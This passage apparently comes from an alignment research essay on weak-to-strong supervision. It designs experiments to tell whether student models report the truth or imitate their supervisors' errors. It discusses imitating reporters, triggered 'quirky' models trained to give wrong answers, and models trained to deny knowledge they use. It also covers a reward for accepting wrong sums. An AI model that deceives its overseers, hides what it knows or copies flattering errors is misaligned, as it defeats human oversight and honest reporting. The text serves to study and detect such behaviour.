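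How students are trained also affects which mistakes they copy. Li and colleagues tested the scoring method that Bao and colleagues used in most of their chains. In short training runs, students hardly picked up a mistake that they almost never made on their own. But when a Qwen3 student already made the mistake in about one answer in a thousand, it came to make it at least half as often as its supervisor did. The supervisors in this experiment were larger than the students, but if the same holds in weak-to-strong chains, the mistakes that pass through the most models will be the ones that later models are already prone to.

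### When a student labels its own data

A student can also label data for a second version of itself of the same size. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested this self-bootstrapping on eight datasets covering skills such as mathematics, planning and fact-checking. They trained students on labels from the next smaller model, had those students relabel the same questions, and trained second versions on the new labels.

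The second version was less accurate than the first for all three pairs of model sizes. This is surprising, because the students' labels were more accurate than the original supervisors' labels. Mixing the two sets of labels worked better than using only the students' labels, but no better than using only the supervisors'.

Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence. The students got some questions wrong that their supervisors had got right, and once a student labels its own data, the labels no longer contradict those wrong answers. These labels also give the student less variety, so training on them mostly reinforces its existing predictions.

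The evidence for overconfidence is indirect, since any imperfect student will miss some questions that its supervisor got right. Reusing the same questions may also have done harm, because the student had already trained on the supervisor's wrong answers to them. Shi and colleagues had better results when they had their student answer questions left out of its training and kept only the answers it gave consistently. So self-bootstrapping doesn't always fail, but a student's own labels need an outside check or some filtering before they are worth training on.

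### A sequence of reporters

The Alignment Research Center's prize contest produced a related proposal, in which each model builds directly on the previous one rather than learning from its labels. Each predictor in a series $M_1, \dots, M_N$ is better than the last at predicting events in the world. Each has a reporter, $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which answers people's questions using information from its predictor. Training favours a simple *change* from each reporter to the next, rather than a simple final reporter.

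For a simple enough predictor, reporting the truth may be the easiest way to answer questions, so $R_1$ could well be a truth reporter. Turning a truth reporter into an imitator always takes some minimum amount of change. The hope is that if each predictor differs only slightly from the last, keeping the reporter truthful will always take less change than that. Suppose switching to imitation takes 1,000 bits and each truthful update takes 50. A hundred updates total 5,000 bits, but each one still takes fewer bits than switching would.

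The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new way of predicting. In the Game of Life simulation, cells on a grid turn on and off according to simple rules, and some patterns of cells, called gliders, move across the grid. A predictor could track every cell or track gliders, and there is no obvious halfway point between the two. It might begin with cells, then add a glider model and gradually give it more weight. Its predictions would change smoothly, but as soon as it used gliders at all, a truth reporter would need a whole new translation from gliders into terms people understand.

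If that translation takes 5,000 bits and imitation takes 1,000, training will favour adding an imitator for whatever the predictor represents through gliders. The reporter then gives true answers about some things and imitates human answers about others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

One reply is that a predictor with both models might learn to translate between them to make better predictions, and the truth reporter could then use that translation. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this would happen in the hard cases, where translation is more complex than either model. In those cases, the predictor might do better by improving the glider model until it replaced the other model.

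The same worry applies to a chain of students. If the next model represents the task in a new way, good results at earlier steps may be weak evidence of how well that model will do.

### What to record at each step

To separate inherited mistakes from new ones, an experimenter needs a single test set with ground truth that no model in the chain trains on. For each student in the chain, it helps to keep the test answers of four versions:

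- the student itself
- the same model before fine-tuning
- a ceiling model of the same size
- a student of the same size trained directly on the first supervisor's labels, with the same number of labels.

The records should contain the actual answers and their probabilities, since a list of which answers were right can't show whether two models made the same mistake. For written answers, the records should include several random samples, because an inherited mistake may not appear in a model's most likely answer.

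Zhou and colleagues sort questions in a way that works well here: both models right, only the student right, only the supervisor right, both wrong with the same answer, and both wrong with different answers. Comparing each student with the model before it gives the copy rate for that step. Comparing it with the first supervisor as well gives the number of original mistakes that remain. The history of each mistake then suggests where it came from:

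| Answers along the chain | Likely source of the last student's mistake |
|---|---|
| Every model gives the same wrong answer, but the ceiling models are right | The first supervisor |
| The wrong answer first appears in one student and all later ones repeat it, but the ceiling models are right | The student where it first appeared |
| The first supervisor is wrong, a later model is right, and the last student is wrong again | The last student itself, or other labels that misled it |
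| The last student's ceiling model, or the same model before fine-tuning, gives the same wrong answer | Possibly the last student itself, even if earlier models made the mistake too |

Some of these histories will be coincidences, because a different sample of training data changes some of a model's answers by chance, and this can happen at several steps in a chain. Running each step twice, with different questions but the same labelling model, helps to identify these coincidences. If both students repeat a mistake that their ceiling models avoid, they probably inherited it, but if only one does, it may have been chance.

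## Designing an experiment that tells truth from better imitation

None of the experiments with pooled, assisted or chained supervisors measured how often the student copies mistakes that only the strengthened supervisor makes. To measure this, an experimenter has to train students on several sets of labels that differ in controlled ways, then compare their answers on a fairly small group of test questions. In the example below, the questions are yes/no, the original supervisor (A) gets 70% of them right, and the strengthened supervisor (B) gets 80%.

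### Four sets of labels

The experimenter takes 10,000 questions that neither supervisor has seen, makes four sets of labels for them, and trains a fresh copy of the same student on each set. The accuracies in the last column are invented.

| Labels | How to make them | Wrong labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A answers every question | 3,000 | 80% |
| Strengthened | B answers every question | 2,000 | 86% |
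| Part-corrected | Take A's labels and correct 1,000 randomly chosen mistakes | 2,000 | 83% |
| Random-flip | Take the ground truth and flip 2,000 randomly chosen labels | 2,000 | 89% |

B's student beats A's by 6 points, which is the total effect of strengthening the supervisor. The part-corrected labels are as accurate as B's but contain only A's mistakes. Training on them adds 3 points, so correcting that many mistakes at random would have produced about half of the improvement. The other 3 points depend on which mistakes B makes. If B's student had only matched the student trained on part-corrected labels, strengthening the supervisor would have helped no more than random corrections. If it had done worse, B's mistakes would probably be easier to learn than A's.

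The random-flip labels are also 80% accurate, but their mistakes follow no pattern, so students mostly average them out. B's student scores 3 points lower than the random-flip student, and this gap is roughly how much the pattern in B's mistakes still hurts it.

Random correction is a poor comparison if it corrects too many of A's mistakes. Suppose A calls every cow on a beach a camel. Correcting a third of A's mistakes leaves most beach cows with the wrong label, so a student can learn the rule. But if B were 90% accurate, the experimenter would have to correct two thirds of A's mistakes. Most beach cows would then have the right label, and the student might not learn the rule at all. The comparison is therefore safest when B makes more than half as many mistakes as A.

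All four students need the same questions and the same number of training steps. If the supervisors give probabilities, the experimenter should round them to yes or no. Otherwise B's student would also learn how confident B was, which the random-flip student can't learn. The experiment also needs a ceiling model, trained on all 10,000 correct labels.

If B is a pool of supervisors, the experimenter should decide in advance which baseline the student has to beat. Li and Cai show that a student can beat the pooled labels but not the best single supervisor, or the reverse, and that neither result means it has matched a student trained on clean labels.

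### The decisive questions

Both supervisors then answer 2,000 test questions, which fall into four groups:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,340 | 60 |
| A wrong | 260 | 340 |

The decisive questions are the 60 that A gets right and B gets wrong. Strengthening the supervisor introduced these mistakes, perhaps because an AI critic persuaded it of something false. Only B's student could have learned them from its labels, and it should repeat them if it is imitating its supervisor rather than reporting the truth.

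Suppose B's student repeats 33 of the 60 mistakes (55%), while A's student gives the same wrong answer on 9 (15%). The student probably makes those 9 mistakes on its own. The other 40 percentage points come from training on B's labels instead of A's.

With only 60 questions, the 55% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true rate could be from 42% to 68%. The margin on the 40-point difference is between 12 and 19 points, and is smallest if B's student also fails the 9 questions that A's student fails. Either way, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

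A's student may have learned from A's labels how to answer some of these questions correctly, which would make the 15% baseline too low. The same model before fine-tuning is a second baseline without this problem, as long as it can already do the task reasonably well.

The next step is to look at the questions that the ceiling model answers correctly. A student that reports the truth but doesn't know the answer might reasonably accept what the labels suggest, so only questions within its knowledge distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the results are:

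| | Decisive questions | B's student repeats the mistake | A's student gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling model right | 45 | 22 (49%) | 3 (7%) |
| Ceiling model wrong | 15 | 11 (73%) | 6 (40%) |

The difference is 42 points on questions the ceiling model answers correctly, so B's student is copying even when it could have answered correctly.

Some of B's 60 mistakes may be lapses that it wouldn't repeat. These lapses follow no pattern, so even a perfect imitator would get those questions right, and B's student would seem more truthful than it is. To avoid this, the experimenter can have B answer the test questions twice and keep only the mistakes it makes both times. If B includes an AI helper, the helper should write new advice for the second round.

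The other groups are less informative. Under either explanation, B's student should do well on the 260 questions that B corrected, so those questions mainly test whether it learned from the new labels. On the 340 questions that both supervisors get wrong, both students may have learned the mistake, so each has to be compared with the ceiling model instead of with the other student.

### How many questions and training runs

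To find out whether two students' copy rates differ, an experimenter needs enough supervisor mistakes to test them on. A standard approximation gives the number for each student:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two copy rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a copy rate of 50% from one of 60% takes

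$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25+0.24)}{0.01} \approx 385$$

mistakes for each student. If a supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, that requires a test of about 1,900 questions. Many weak-to-strong experiments use smaller tests, and could easily miss a difference of this size.

The formula assumes that the two students face different mistakes. If they face the same ones, as on the 340 questions above, the experimenter can compare the students question by question, which requires fewer questions. For example, if the students give different answers on only 20% of the mistakes, about 155 mistakes are enough to detect a 10-point difference.

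Large differences take far fewer questions to detect. By the same formula, 19 decisive questions would usually be enough to tell 15% from 55%, but telling 15% from 25% would take 248. If 3% of questions are decisive, as in the example, both supervisors would have to answer about 8,300 questions to produce 248 decisive ones.

Experts only have to check the questions on which the supervisors disagree, because these include every decisive question. In the example, that is 16% of the 8,300, or about 1,300 questions.

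These calculations ignore differences between training runs, which can be large. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a Qwen model from accepting wrong answers to simple sums, and ran the same training with nine random seeds. Six runs worked well and three failed. On average, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points. Someone who ran the experiment only once could have concluded either that the training worked or that it failed. An experimenter should therefore train several students, perhaps five, on each set of labels and check that the difference between sets is larger than the differences within them.

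### More labels and larger students

If the student imitates, more labels should lead it to copy more of the decisive mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that naive training on unlimited data would produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. An experiment with a single training length could therefore end before an imitating student has learned to copy those mistakes.

One way to test this is to train students on 2,500, 10,000 and 40,000 labels, each for one pass, and another student for four passes through the 10,000 labels, which matches the number of training steps for 40,000. If only the student with 40,000 different labels copies more than the student that sees 10,000 once, the extra evidence about B's habits is probably responsible. If both do, the length of training may matter more. If the random-flip student's accuracy also falls with more passes, some of the damage is ordinary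 memorisation of wrong labels.

To test a larger student, the experimenter needs a ceiling model of the same size and larger versions of both A's and B's students. The gap between those two students is a better measure than a larger student's raw copy rate, which can fall even if the student imitates more.

### Planting a mistake

Real supervisors may make too few new mistakes, and the rule behind them can be hard to identify. An experimenter can instead plant a mistake with a known rule, for example by changing B's labels so that every cow wearing a halter is labelled a camel. Testing the student on hundreds of new photographs of cows in halters would then show how well it has learned the rule. A control student should train on labels with the same number of mistakes, assigned to cows at random. If only the student trained on the planted rule gets the cows in halters wrong, it has learned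 the rule rather than become worse at recognising cows.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) provide ready-made rules in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They built 12 datasets of yes/no questions, each with correct labels and wrong labels that follow a somewhat plausible rule. Under one rule, a city counts as being in the northern hemisphere if it is in the eastern hemisphere, and under another, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned eight models on each dataset to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to follow the wrong rule when "Bob" appeared.

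This differs from weak-to-strong training because the names indicate whose answers the model should give. An experimenter could test whether a student imitates without being told to by changing some of B's labels with the same rules and leaving out the names.

Some rules may be too hard to learn. Mallen and colleagues' models struggled with the wrong labels for two datasets, on capital cities and book authors. If a student doesn't copy such a rule, it may have been unable to learn it. The experimenter should therefore first train a copy of the student only on examples of the rule. If that copy still can't apply the rule to new questions, the rule is unsuitable as a planted mistake.

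The mistake should also be one that the student doesn't already make. Harris and colleagues rewarded their Qwen model for agreeing with wrong sums, but its false-positive rate was 47.4% before training and 47.9% afterwards, so there was no sign that the reward had taught it anything. Their other experiment worked better in this respect, because a Llama model gave even-handed answers to 82.0% of paired political prompts before training on politically slanted articles and 49.8% afterwards.

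Planting both an obvious mistake and a subtle one is useful because some features of a question are much more salient to models than others. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods for getting true answers from a model without correct labels for the task itself. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and altered one at random. When they added a character who agreed with the altered solution, most methods became more than 10 points less accurate. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

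Canavan and colleagues also asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning. The exceptions were ensembles, which combine many possible "truth" directions in the model's activations. But ensembles did not solve a similar problem with offensive comments, where the methods tended to detect general toxicity even when asked to detect sexual content. A companion article, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), describes a model that repeatedly labelled its own examples and ended up marking every liberal answer as correct.

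Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuned students, so their results suggest which features to try but don't show how often a student would copy them from labels. A student that doesn't learn a rule about verb tense might still learn to agree with whoever appears in the question.

### Checking whether the student knows better

A student that repeats a decisive mistake may still encode the right answer in its activations. If it does, the case for imitation is much stronger, because missing information can't explain the mistake. One way to check is to train a linear probe on those activations.

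Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions containing Alice's name and tested them on hard questions containing Bob's, which the models had learned to answer wrongly. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's labels and one that had learned the truth. Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong output. For one model, average recovery across the probes fell from 63% to 41% when the questions were worded in many styles.

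In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers could train the probe on questions that both supervisors answer correctly, then use it to predict the answers to the decisive questions. If the probe gives the right answer where the student repeats B's mistake, the student probably encodes the right answer even though it doesn't output it. If the probe gives B's answer, the result is harder to interpret, because B's answers to the training questions were all correct, so the probe could have learned to predict either the truth or B's answers.

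Burns and colleagues found some evidence that students encode more of the truth than their answers show. A probe trained on ground truth was 72% accurate on the original large model and 78% accurate on the same model after fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's labels. On the fine-tuned model, the probe was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, though it had the advantage of training on correct labels.

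Another approach is to write the start of the student's answer, such as "The animal is actually a", and let the student continue. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One behaved as though it knew that the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. Starting the model's reply for it was their most effective way of revealing such secrets. They published the models, so an experimenter can test a technique on them before using it to study a student.

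### An arm with fewer, better labels

The four main sets contain equal numbers of labels, but AI-assisted labels may cost much more than ordinary ones. A fifth set can test whether the money would be better spent on correct labels. If B's labels cost \$2 each and an expert's cost \$20, the money for 10,000 labels from B would buy 1,000 correct ones.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice by training Llama 3 8B on a mixture of labels from a much smaller model and correct labels. They set the price of a correct label at \$1 and a weak one at \$0.10. Averaged over five tasks, the best use of the budget was:

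| Budget | Best choice |
|---|---|
| \$64 or less | Only weak labels |
| \$256 to \$512 | Many weak labels, then some correct ones |
| \$1,024 or more | Only correct labels |

More capable models may need very few correct labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark with only ten, though differences in how OpenAI trains its models may have contributed. If a student needs so few, training it on a small set of expert labels could easily work better than using a strengthened supervisor.

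The prices in this study are arbitrary and leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model. An experimenter whose supervisor is also a fine-tuned model should include that cost. The clean-label student can't show whether B's student imitates. But if the clean-label student is more accurate than B's student for the same money, strengthening the supervisor may not be worthwhile, even if B's student copies nothing.

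### How the design can mislead

If the student read the test questions, or something similar, during pretraining, the experiment will overstate its tendency to report the truth. One warning sign is that the student is less accurate on equally difficult questions written after its training data cutoff.

Forecasting questions can help because nobody knew the answers before a certain date. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions whose outcomes were already known. Some errors clustered at the extremes, which suggests the models had seen some of the outcomes in training.

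Burns and colleagues used their image experiment with AlexNet to avoid this problem. The stronger models had learned from photographs without labels, yet they recovered about half of the gap. So a student can beat its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining, though seeing them may still explain part of the results on language tasks.

**The ceiling may be set too low.** If the ceiling model fails questions that the student could have answered, the experimenter will wrongly attribute some copied mistakes to ignorance. The usual sign is that the student often succeeds where the ceiling model fails. Goel and colleagues found that when the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge the students gained from their supervisors.

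Including this knowledge would raise the ceiling from 86.3% to 89.2%. The supervisors averaged 79.2% and their students 82.5%, so PGR would fall from about 46% to 33%.

A ceiling can also be too low because the model had too few correct labels. Mallen and Belrose found that even 1,024 labels did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's knowledge. In their experiments, adding a few examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points, and this could also raise a ceiling. It also helps to train several ceiling models and count a question as within the student's knowledge if most of them get it right.

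If B gets advice from a model like the student, A's student may make nearly as many of B's new mistakes as B's student does. In the example, A's student might give B's wrong answer on 30 of the 60 decisive questions instead of 9, leaving only 3 of B's student's mistakes that B's labels could explain.

Using another company's model may not be enough to get different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have never announced any connection. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Those figures overstate the models' similarity, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the shared outcomes would make the errors correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. The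 best check is to test the student on B's new mistakes before it trains on any labels.

A related model is also a poor choice for marking written answers. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model judge other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

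A student might avoid a small model's mistakes only because it is bad at imitating that model, having had no practice at predicting it.

To check, the experimenter can train a separate copy of the student to predict what B would say, using many more of B's labels. If this copy can't predict the decisive mistakes either, we can learn very little from the main student's failure to copy them. If it can, the experimenter should repeat the main experiment with students that have first practised predicting B on other topics. A large rise in copying would suggest that the first result depended on the student's inexperience at predicting B.

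Burns and colleagues suggest a more realistic test, in which children of about eight or nine supervise today's best models.

The experimenter can also make the truth easier to learn. Burns and colleagues first trained their students on the text of chatbot conversations, without the labels that showed which replies people preferred. This raised PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points. If training to predict B increases copying and training on unlabelled text from the task reduces it, whether a student imitates may depend largely on what it learned beforehand.

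### Which results would settle the matter

The table gives some possible results for the 60 decisive questions. The third column shows how many of B's mistakes can be predicted by the copy trained to answer "What would B say?"

| B's student repeats | A's student gives the same answer | The trained predictor gets | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 9 | 50 | B's student imitates on many of these questions |
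| 11 | 9 | 50 | B's student could have learned the mistakes but mostly didn't, which favours truth reporting |
| 11 | 9 | 14 | Unclear, because the student may be unable to imitate B |
| 33 | 30 | 50 | Unclear, because the student makes most of these mistakes without B's labels |

Imitation is the more likely explanation if copying also rises with more labels, if the student learns planted mistakes, and if probes find the right answer where the student repeats B's wrong answer. The case for truth reporting is strongest if copying stays low with four times as many labels and in a larger student that predicts B well.

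Familiar questions and inexperience at imitation both make students look more truthful than they might be under human supervisors. If a student copies B's new mistakes anyway, that is fairly convincing evidence of imitation. Avoiding them is weaker evidence of truthfulness, because the student could still become an imitator when questions are less familiar or it has had more practice.

The results could well be mixed. A student might learn the rule about halters but ignore B's subtler mistakes, in which case the experimenter should report the copy rate for each kind of mistake.

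A student that imitates an idealised version of B, without B's careless mistakes, could pass most of these tests. Limiting what B sees can expose such a student. Suppose B labels cropped photographs in which a cow's back looks like a camel's hump, while the student sees the whole animal. However carefully B reasons, it will call some of these cows camels. If the student does the same for new photographs, it has learned what B would conclude from the crop. If it calls them cows, imitation of even an idealised B can't explain its answers.
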